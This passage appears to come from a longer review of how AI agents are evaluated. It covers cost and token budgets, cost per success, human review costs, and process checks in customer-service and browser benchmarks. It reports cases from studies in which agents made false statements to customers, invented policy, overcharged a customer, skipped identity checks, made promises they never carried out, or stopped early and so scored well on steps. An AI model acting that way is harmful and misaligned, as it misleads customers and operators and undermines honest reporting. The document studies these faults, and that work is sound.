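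Other benchmarks build this freedom into the task. *LexiCon* (2025), which tests planning, accepts any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies every constraint, such as doing something at most once or before something else. *CCTU* (2026) uses a language model to add constraints to existing tasks, with a known correct run to ensure that each task stays solvable. Its instructions tell the model not to prescribe that run's exact steps and to remove any demand for particular tools or parameter values.

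Rules like these avoid many false fails, but the designer still has to define their terms. A rule tied to the refund tool, for example, won't catch an agent that uses a different tool to issue store credit instead. Some conditions also depend on interpretation. If the customer answers "I suppose so", a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether that was explicit confirmation.

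## The case for counting time, tokens and money

Two agents can reach the same result by equally acceptable steps while one costs fifty times as much as the other. Cost and time matter in practice because someone pays for every run and often has to wait for it. They also matter scientifically, even to researchers who don't care about the bill, because developers can often raise an agent's score just by letting it try again.

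*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues on scientific grounds that researchers should control for cost whenever they compare agents. At the time, papers on new coding agents weren't reporting cost as a headline figure. One of the paper's examples is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that generates many candidate programs. Its accuracy rose from close to 0% without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If a leaderboard ranks agents by accuracy alone, a team can climb it by spending more, and readers can't tell whether the team also had a good idea.

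### Simple agents against complex ones

They tested the argument on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They took three published agents with elaborate designs. Reflexion has the model write down why its code failed before it tries again, LDB debugs the failing code, and LATS searches through alternative ways of writing the program. Against these, Kapoor and colleagues set GPT-4 on its own and three simple strategies:

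- Retry calls GPT-4 up to five times and stops as soon as the code passes the example tests supplied with the problem.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time the code fails an example test.

The results are averages over five runs of each agent on all the problems. The three published agents also used GPT-4 in the runs below.

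| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

An accuracy table would not show the differences in cost between warming, LDB and LATS. Warming did as well as LDB for less than 40% of the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored slightly lower on average than GPT-4 alone, although the ranges of their five runs overlap.

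HumanEval suits retrying unusually well because its problems are short and come with example tests the agent can use to decide when to stop. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and debugging may help on harder programming tasks, and the models they tested are long out of date. But an elaborate agent should still have to beat a simple one that can spend the same amount of money.

Designers who measure cost can also reduce it. Using HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that kept accuracy high with fewer worked examples. The resulting prompts cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. The savings cover the upfront cost of the search after about 1,350 questions.

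### Dollars for buyers, steadier units for researchers

Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring cost in dollars only for some purposes. A company choosing an agent for its product needs to know today's price. A researcher testing whether a new training method works needs a measurement that stays the same from year to year, and prices fall over time. Large providers may also be able to charge less for reasons unrelated to the model.

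Measures used in place of price can be misleading. In 2024 the AI developer Mistral promoted a model with a chart of "active parameters", the share of a model's internal numbers that it uses for each token. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B seemed to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts next to the dollar figure, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

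A cost measured correctly on a benchmark can differ greatly from the cost in real use. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels, and it asks all the questions about a novel at once. Real readers would probably ask them one at a time, and the model would have to process the novel again for each. Giving the model only the relevant passages costs half as much as supplying the whole novel on NovelQA. When questions are asked one at a time, it costs less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy. A developer who relied on the benchmark's figure would badly underestimate the saving.

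### The case for an ample budget

Strict limits on tokens or money can also hide what a model can do. Testers who want to know whether a model can break into a computer network at all can't tell from a run that stopped for lack of tokens. They need to raise the limit until the score levels off.

The research organisation METR estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR set token limits high enough for success rates to plateau. Every model did better with a larger budget, but most levelled off far below the limit. Once a model's success rate levels off, the exact limit hardly matters and a single score is a fair summary.

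Newer models often don't level off so soon. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported on tests of hacking ability. AISI found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluations typically allow, and that some tasks no model had solved before became solvable.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

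AISI estimates that the best models can complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of 14 hours when given 50 million. The larger budget also makes the past year's trend in time horizons about 60% steeper, so a tight limit can make progress look slower than it is.

These findings are a strong argument against using a small budget to judge whether a model is dangerous, but a weaker one against cost limits in general, because an ability that needs 50 million tokens per task may be too expensive for most users. Large budgets also make testing expensive. Kapoor and colleagues calculated in 2024 that even with a limit of $4 per task, one pass through SWE-bench's more than 2,000 programming problems could cost over $8,000. Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between longer runs and more repetitions. AISI is trying to ease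 this problem by forecasting high-budget scores from cheaper runs.

### When scores keep rising

If a score never levels off as the budget grows, no budget is obviously ample. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how common this is by testing six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model was told after every answer whether it was correct. In the other half, it was told only that the answer had been saved.

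| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

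The spread around the two largest averages is almost as big as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The rows also aren't directly comparable, because the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold while the one for SWE-Bench Pro didn't quite double. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. So more tokens do help on software tasks, and the usual budgets there are already generous.

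On HealthBench, by contrast, the score barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps where a model can search, use tools or check its own work. A model can run a program to see whether it works, but it has no similar way to test medical advice.

Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, but that gain was less even. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the improvement.

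The gain from a larger budget also depends on whether the agent gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. Programmers often have tests that can provide this feedback, but people with hard factual questions usually have no equivalent, so they miss part of the gain.

The scoring rule is also generous, because an attempt keeps the credit for its best answer even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. The curves therefore can't fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

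Heavy token use is a poor sign of an agent's effort or skill. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on very long software projects, with a median of 7.6 million tokens per trial, and ranks the trials within each task by token use. The fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. These results are consistent with the finding that larger limits help, because the trials that use the most tokens include many that are stuck.

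Whether extra spending looks worthwhile also depends on how a benchmark defines success. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the available partial credit with about 37,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 used about 150,000 tokens and scored no higher, at 48.9%. But Claude turned more of its partial progress into finished tasks, which may be what its user wants.

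### Four measures of spending and score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows the score at each level of spending. People still need to summarise such a curve, and can do so in several ways. Let s(x) be an agent's score when it may use up to x dollars, tokens or minutes per task.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | s(B), for a chosen budget B |
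| Spending needed for a fixed score | the smallest x for which s(x) ≥ S, for a chosen score S |
| Return on extra spending | [s(x₂) − s(x₁)] ÷ log₁₀(x₂ ÷ x₁), the points gained per tenfold increase |
| Score adjusted for spending | the score a for which U(a, 0) equals the highest value of U(s(x), x) |

U is a utility function, a stated rule for trading score against money. The adjusted score is the score that, at no cost, would be worth as much to the user as the agent's result at its best budget.

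The measures can rank the same agents differently. Suppose that two invented agents, P and Q, solve these shares of a benchmark's tasks:

| Spending per task | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 20% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $10 | 52% | 75% |

P scores higher at $0.10, Q scores higher at $10, and they tie at $1. Both need $1 to reach 50%, and only Q reaches 70%, which takes $10. Raising the budget from $1 to $10 adds 2 points to P's score and 25 to Q's.

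To calculate the adjusted score, let V be the dollar value of a solved task and let U = V × s − x. If V is $5, P does best at ten cents, where U is 5 × 0.40 − 0.10, or $1.90 per task. Dividing U by V gives P an adjusted score of 38%. Q does best at $1 and scores 30%. If V is $100, P scores 49% and Q scores 65%, so the ranking reverses.

A single fixed budget is easy to understand, but the choice of budget may determine which agent wins. The spending needed to reach a fixed score shows how quickly a known ability is getting cheaper, but it has no finite value for an agent that never reaches that score. The score gained from extra spending shows whether a test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues calculate this gain between half the token limit and the full limit, and consider growth weak if it is less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were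 still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

The adjusted score comes closest to what a buyer needs, but someone has to set a value for each solved task. The formula used here also counts a rise from 40% to 45% the same as one from 95% to 100%. For a job that nobody can supervise closely, the last five points may be worth far more.

### Cost per success

A simpler measure needs no utility function. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the average cost of an attempt (c) by its chance of success (p):

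cost per success = c ÷ p.

An agent that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed. An agent that costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts, so each success costs $0.50. One that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 15% of the time needs about 6.7 attempts, so each success costs about $0.67, a third more than with the first agent.

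The formula assumes that retries are independent, but real agents often fail the same tasks repeatedly, as GPT-4o did on *τ-bench*. Dividing the total cost by the number of successes still gives a correct average, but retrying won't help with a task the agent can never solve. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost separately for each problem, and treat it as infinite if the model never succeeds.

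They deal with those infinite costs by adding a human expert as an alternative and choosing the cheapest option for each problem. On 16 of the *τ-bench* customer-service tasks, they estimated that a person would cost $2.06 per task. The average fell to $1.22 with a choice between GPT-4o and a human, and to $0.73 with a choice among nine models and a human. An operator could reach $0.73 only by knowing in advance which model suits which customer.

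Retrying also requires a way to recognise success. Erol and colleagues showed why by telling a small model to guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The guesser's cost was about $0.0002 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best real model, including the human expert's fees where the model was no help. But the guesser is useless, because only someone who already knows the answer can tell which guesses are right. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding such guessers, requiring several successes in a row, or charging for failed attempts.

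Checking costs money too. If each check costs k, the cost per success becomes (c + k) ÷ p. If the cheaper agent's price falls to $0.05 per attempt, it costs $0.33 per success, less than the more reliable agent's $0.50. But if every attempt needs a ten-cent check, the cheaper agent's cost per success rises to $1.00, while the more reliable agent's rises only to about $0.63. Even a check costing just over three cents would reverse the ranking. Some failures also do harm that a retry can't undo, such as sending a refund to the wrong person.

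Counting time can lead to a different choice from counting money. Erol and colleagues had models answer each question three or four times and take the majority answer. This did not reduce the lowest cost per success on any of their six main datasets, because each extra answer costs as much as the first. But if the models generate the answers in parallel, the user waits only about as long as for one, so a company that cares mainly about speed might reasonably pay for the extra answers.

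### Review and rework

In professional work, a person often has to check the model's output, and their time costs money. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, includes this cost. On the 220 tasks analysed, an expert took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, worth $361 in wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86.

They consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

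M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of review, H the cost of doing the job by hand, and w the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. For GPT-5, that comes to roughly $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307. If the expert keeps resampling until the work is good enough, the expected cost is (M + R) ÷ w, which is cost per success with review included.

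| Model | Win rate | Savings ignoring review and quality | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times cheaper | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times cheaper | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times cheaper | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times cheaper | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The last two columns divide the cost of an unaided expert by the cost with the model, so a figure below 1 means using the model loses money. GPT-4o looks by far the cheapest only when the cost of checking its work is left out. The time savings shrink in the same way. GPT-5 goes from 90 times faster than an unaided expert to 1.12 times faster with one try.

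With these averages, a model saves money only if its win rate exceeds (M + R) ÷ H, or about 24%. The price of tokens hardly matters, because GPT-5's 76 cents is about a quarter of one percent of the $307, while raising its win rate by ten percentage points would save $36 per task. For work like this, spending several more dollars on tokens makes sense if it improves the result, and a ranking by token cost would mislead buyers.

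The win rates are for models from 2024 and 2025, and the calculation is rough even for them. It assumes that the expert redoes every task on which the human's work was better. But when other experts graded GPT-5's losing entries, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", so many of those entries would have needed only small repairs or none. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of reviewing human work, which makes the model look worse.

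Leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes favours the model. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. If a reviewer misses one, it could cost far more than the $54 the model saves on an average task.

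## Do process checks add reliable information?

A process check is worth including in a benchmark if it finds faults that outcome checks miss and another grader would find the same faults. Two studies from March 2026 tested the first condition by re-examining customer-service runs that had already passed. Both found violations in a large share of these runs, but they counted harmless breaches of protocol along with serious ones. On the second condition, graders agree fairly well about whether an agent took a specific action, but less well about whether it went about the job properly.

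### Violations in runs that passed

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs on the airline and retail tasks of *τ-bench*. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, scores each run on four axes:

- Utility is success by the benchmark's own test.
- Efficiency covers turns, time, tokens and tool calls, including redundant calls.
- Interaction quality covers how much effort the customer had to make, and whether the agent respected her wishes and answered her questions.
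- Procedural integrity covers whether the agent's actions and statements fit the policy and the records.

The fourth axis compares what the agent read, what it said and what it did:

| Comparison | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Data it read and what it said | Telling a customer that a flight leaves at 5 p.m. when the tool returned 11 p.m. |
| Policy it was given and what it said | Inventing a 48-hour free cancellation window |
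| Policy it was given and what it did | Switching to another payment method without asking |
| What it said and what it did | Agreeing to make a change and never calling the tool |

Three models attempted each task four times. GPT-5 was given the policy and the answer key and judged every run. Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if it passes *τ-bench* but fails any of these four comparisons, ignores the customer's stated wishes or leaves a question unanswered.

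| Model and tasks | Runs that passed | Passed without a violation | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral beats Kimi by the ordinary score but falls behind it once violations count. In either set, no model completed more than 24% of the tasks in all four attempts without a violation.

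One of Mistral's passing runs contains an error that a comparison of records can miss. The agent quoted a customer named Omar Rossi $69 for a flight upgrade, he agreed, and it charged his gift card $209. The run passed because the final booking matched the answer key, and the price he had agreed to appears only in the conversation.

Most of the 178 violations that Cao and colleagues list in the airline runs that passed involved something the agent said. False or unsupported statements about the policy or the data made up 95 of them, 50 were breaches of policy, such as forbidden actions and offers, 22 were mismatches between words and actions, and 11 concerned the customer's wishes or questions. Asking a judge narrow questions, as ThinkingBox does, could catch some of the false statements.

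Other runs passed by accident. In one, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. Mistral agreed and also promised her a $100 certificate. The conversation ended before Mistral did either, so the database stayed unchanged, which was the correct end state. When the correct result is to change nothing, an outcome check passes both a proper refusal and a promise that the agent never carries out.

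### How far to trust the 27% to 78%

GPT-5 judged both its own runs and those of the other models, and it got the best results. To test the judge, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes it had flagged. They confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags for each model, so false alarms hardly affect the results. Correcting for them would lower GPT-5's airline figure from about 27% to 25%.

They did not do the same for the runs that the judge had cleared. If the judge missed violations there, the true shares are higher, and if it missed more of them in its own runs, GPT-5's lead is overstated. The evidence for the retail figures is also weaker, because the human check there was part of a random sample of 150 judgements, of which 134 proved correct.

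An automatic test gave similar results but is less convincing. The judge flagged 171 actions as harmful and forbidden, and in 155 of them the agent had made a call missing from the answer key. But an answer key lists one acceptable way to do the task, so a call missing from it may still be allowed.

A fault in the benchmark caused at least four of Mistral's 14 mismatches between words and actions. The language model that plays the customer sometimes writes "yes, go ahead" and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never gets a turn to act.

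The same thing happened to GPT-5 with the customer who had the family emergency. It correctly refused to cancel her ticket, change it or add insurance. It then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allows, and she accepted in a message that also ended the conversation. The run passed because the answer key allowed no changes to the database, so it would have failed if GPT-5 had made the booking. The judge recorded the missing booking as a violation. It also recorded a genuine violation, because GPT-5 had tried to transfer her to a human after she refused. Cao and colleagues say that faults of this sort affected only a few cases.

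Three models are also too few to support the paper's claim that integrity is independent of the other axes. On the airline tasks, the models rank in the same order by policy compliance as by success.

The biggest gap in the study is severity. A run with one misleading sentence counts the same as a run that overcharges a customer, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Their published cases include several that could do real harm:

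- Kimi told a passenger that a flight would leave six hours earlier than it actually did.
- GPT-5 described a regular customer as a Gold member when it transferred her to a human colleague, who might then have given her compensation she wasn't owed.
- Mistral quoted a party of three the price for one person.

Other violations are milder: some agents transferred a customer to a human unnecessarily, and Kimi's answer that basic economy tickets can't be modified left out the exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues chose the detailed Kimi and Mistral examples for their severity, so we can't use them to estimate how common serious harm is. The study is good evidence that outcome checks miss some serious faults, but it doesn't establish that 27% to 78% of passes were seriously faulty.

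### One rule behind most of AgentPex's violations

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a tool that derives its process checks from the agent's own instructions. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's instructions and tool descriptions and lists the explicit rules. For the airline agent in one example, it found 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order or combination of its actions.
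2. The model also predicts a plan for the task and the state in which it should end.
3. LLM judges compare the run with the rules, the plan and the predicted state.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 runs on τ²-bench, using GPT-5 mini for all three steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, got a perfect score in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%).

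That figure depends almost entirely on one rule in the instructions, which forbids the agent to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call. AgentPex counted 723 violations across all 140 of Claude's runs, and 449 of them were breaches of this rule. Those breaches occurred in 128 runs. Since only 12 runs had none, at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have included a breach, so at most two of the 48 flagged runs didn't. Some of the 46 probably contained other violations too, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many runs would still be flagged without this rule.

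Breaking it usually does no harm. In the main AgentPex example, a customer named Sophia has seven reservations and suspects that she booked some by mistake. Claude finds the clashes, asks which flights to cancel, and cancels the two she names. AgentPex flags four messages that combined text with a tool call. It also flags comments such as "now makes more sense", said of her itinerary, because the instructions forbid subjective comments. Finally, it flags Claude for not fetching the records again to confirm the cancellations. That is a sensible precaution, since a tool can fail silently, but the requirement came from the plan that AgentPex had predicted.

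The breakdown by type of violation is more useful than the total:

| Violations counted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent together with a tool call | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Subjective comments | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Several tool calls in one turn | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Required identity check skipped | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Claude had far more total violations than o4-mini, but o4-mini was the only one of the three models to change customers' accounts without checking who they were. Most companies would consider that much more serious than a badly timed sentence. The models' pass rates were all between 38% and 41%, so they don't reflect this difference. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often it happens, but enough for an operator to know what to test next.

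Claude also did calculations without the calculator tool 11 times when the rules required it. Sharma and colleagues accept that this can look like a feature when the answer is right, since it saves a tool call. They suggest that instructions should distinguish mandatory rules from advice. A benchmark needs the same distinction, because a judge that treats every sentence of a prompt as binding will report many violations that nobody wants to fix.

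The checks on AgentPex's judge were small. People reviewed 13 of the violations it reported and found all of them genuine. Nine of ten extracted rules fully matched the instructions, and the tenth lacked a condition. AgentPex can also list the same instruction under two headings and penalise one mistake twice, which lowers the scores it gives.

### How well people agree

If two people who watch the same run disagree about whether the agent worked properly, a process score partly reflects who did the grading. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement on runs by Fara-7B, a small model that operates a web browser. Pairs of annotators independently judged about a hundred runs, answering one question about the outcome (whether a reasonable user would consider the task done) and one about the process (how well the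 agent carried it out, given the obstacles it met).

Raw agreement can mislead because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the annotators judged | Agreement | Kappa |
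|---|---|---|
| Outcome, yes or no | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process, from a rubric score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

Annotators agreed less about process than about outcome, although they were far from unanimous about either. A detailed rubric didn't improve agreement. Annotators' scores were often similar but fell on opposite sides of the 0.8 cut-off.

The annotators then saw the verdicts and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, an LLM judge that Rosset and colleagues had built. Agreement on outcomes rose slightly, to 82.5%, but agreement on process stayed at 72.8%. Kappa for outcomes fell to 0.53, presumably because the annotators now marked more runs as failures, which makes chance agreement more likely. The verifier's output could reveal facts the annotators had missed, which settled some disagreements about outcomes. Disagreements about process seem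 to depend more on what each person considers good enough.

An agent's careful process can also mislead a grader. One annotator described a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters and sorted by price, so the annotator was inclined to trust it, but the verifier detected a cheaper car visible in the results. Annotators changed 34 outcome judgements after seeing the verifier's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure.

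In this study, an agent that reaches a login wall it can't pass and reports it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. Graders therefore have to judge how hard the agent should have tried and which obstacles were its own fault. This is harder than deciding whether an identity check took place, so the results don't show that people would disagree equally about every process check.

### Labels for single steps

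Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *AgentProcessBench*. They collected 1,000 runs by five models on tasks from four benchmarks, and two experts labelled every step as helpful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong (−1). Across 8,509 steps, the experts agreed 89.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

For each run, the annotators could see the official solution and the labels that three language models had given. Fan and colleagues worried that this might have swayed them, so a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. This suggests the models' influence was modest, but it doesn't measure how often two unaided experts would agree.

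The labelling rules also make agreement easier. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it counts as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose a ten-step run goes wrong at step three and never recovers. Two experts who agree about step three will then agree about the seven remaining labels, though they have made only one judgement.

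Unlike *AgentProcessBench*, Rosset and colleagues penalize a mistake but not the correct steps that depend on it. In one of their examples, the agent has to find which member of two boy bands has the longest surname and report that person's net worth. It picks Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looks up Timberlake's net worth. Their rubric deducts points for the wrong name but not for the lookup, which *AgentProcessBench* would also mark wrong. Their rule is better for locating a fault, while the *AgentProcessBench* rule avoids rewarding work that could no longer help the user. A process score of 70% means something different under each rule, so a benchmark has to publish its rule along with the score.

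Step labels can also make comparisons between agents misleading, because stopping early can raise an agent's share of correct steps. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes. In a hypothetical case, two agents each take three good steps and then make a mistake. If one stops there, 75% of its steps are good. If the other takes six more steps that build on the mistake, its share falls to 30%, though neither agent finishes the task.

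*ClawTrack* also averages its process score over turns, but its separate threshold for the task stops an agent from passing just by giving up. A benchmark that reports the share of good steps separately lacks this protection.

Language models are less reliable than the experts at labelling steps. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, gave the same label as the experts on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of any, in only 65.8% of runs. The models tended to be lenient and had most trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later.

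### Narrow questions about recorded actions

Process grades look more reliable when each criterion is about a specific event. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested a grading system called Sauron on 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 as a personal assistant. People had labelled 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. Of these, 411 were about the process, such as whether the agent consulted the user's Chase account before reporting a total. The other 2,175 were about the outcome, such as whether the stored savings goal was $20,000.

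Sauron separates looking for evidence from checking it:

1. A planning model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence.
2. An investigator searches the trajectory and the final state with small queries and proposes factual claims, each with its exact source.
3. A separate checker retrieves the source and rejects any claim that it doesn't support. A program compares exact values, and a language model that sees only the claim and the cited passage handles the rest.
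4. The system accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it. If the investigator can't settle a criterion within its budget, the criterion counts as unmet.

The main measure is F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria that the system found with the share of criteria it reported as unmet that really were unmet. A perfect score is 1.

| Grading system | Evidence available | F1, process criteria | F1, outcome criteria |
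|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | trajectory and final state | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | final state | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Sauron graded process criteria as accurately as outcome criteria. This fits the results of Gritta and colleagues, whose best judge agreed with people on at least 95% of yes-or-no checklist questions. Narrow wording isn't always enough, though, since the judge that Ye and colleagues tested missed 44% of safety violations even though it was given the rules.

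Gandalf did surprisingly well on process criteria, given that it has no access to the process. Some actions leave traces in the final state, and the agent's closing message often describes the rest fairly. But the message helps only when it is accurate. Sanayei and colleagues also made 637 pairs of runs, each consisting of a clean version and one with an inserted fault, such as a false claim or an action that silently failed.

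| Grading system | Faults detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf, without the trajectory | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, with the full trajectory | 74% | 7% |

Gandalf could barely tell faulty runs from clean ones without the trajectory, and although it did much better with it, it still missed a quarter of the faults. A judge therefore needs the trajectory and a reliable way to search it. Real faults may be harder to find than inserted ones, and an agent that had learned to fool Sauron would be a tougher test than any in the study.

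Sanayei and colleagues read all 65 criteria on which Sauron's judgments differed from the human labels. In 62 of them, the difference was over how to read the criterion, not what had happened. Sauron was usually stricter. For example, it would mark a criterion unmet because one clause failed, while the annotators considered it satisfied overall. Designers could avoid some of these differences by splitting compound criteria and saying which details matter.

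All 100 runs came from one agent doing one kind of job, so the scores may not apply to other work. Still, the contrast with the browser study suggests that people can agree on whether an agent opened a particular account before writing a report, even when they disagree about whether it made a reasonable effort.

### Whether process grades predict success

Another test of a process measure is whether runs that score well on it are more likely to succeed. AgentPex found a modest link. Its scores for compliance with the rules on what an agent may say averaged 70 for runs that passed τ²-bench and 57 for runs that failed. In a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing run, the failing run would have the lower score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A cut-off of 65 points would catch 48% of the failures. These scores could be useful where no answer key exists, but they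 are a poor substitute for one.

The labels in *AgentProcessBench* separate success from failure much more clearly:

| Source of tasks | Wrong steps in failed runs | Wrong steps in successful runs | Average steps, failed runs | Average steps, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65% | 14% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| GAIA | 63% | 12% | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 32% | 4% | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| τ²-bench | 48% | 8% | 15.8 | 12.6 |

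Part of this link comes from the method, because the experts could see the official solutions and the rule about dependent steps spreads one fatal mistake over the rest of a run. The labels describe failed runs well, but they don't independently predict failure.

Fan and colleagues ran a fairer test in which a judge chose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA question without seeing the answer. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked the first attempt it thought had succeeded, that attempt was correct 56.6% of the time. When it also used its own grades for the steps to choose among the promising attempts, its accuracy rose to 64.2%. All five judges improved, by between 2 and 15 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, which would make the smallest gains one question and DeepSeek's gain four. Process grades probably contain some extra information about success, but this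 test is too small to measure how much.

The result also depended on how the judge treated steps that rely on earlier ones. When DeepSeek graded each step independently, its accuracy dropped from 64.2% to 50.9%. The same change raised the accuracy of the version without extended reasoning from 49.1% to 52.8%. Penalizing the steps that depend on a mistake seems to help only if the judge can identify the mistake.

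A process check can be worth having even if it doesn't predict success. Suppose that one caller in 200 who asks for a refund is an impostor. An agent that never checks identity would still pay the right person 99.5% of the time. A benchmark with 100 randomly chosen calls would contain no impostor about 61% of the time, in which case checking identity would have no connection with the result. The company would still want the check, because it prevents a rare but expensive mistake. Omar Rossi's $209 charge is a clearer case, because the run passed even though the customer was overcharged.

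A rule that every agent obeys can't help predict which runs will succeed, but that isn't a good reason to drop it. For example, all three models that Cao and colleagues tested had perfect scores for protecting personal data, so those scores can't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

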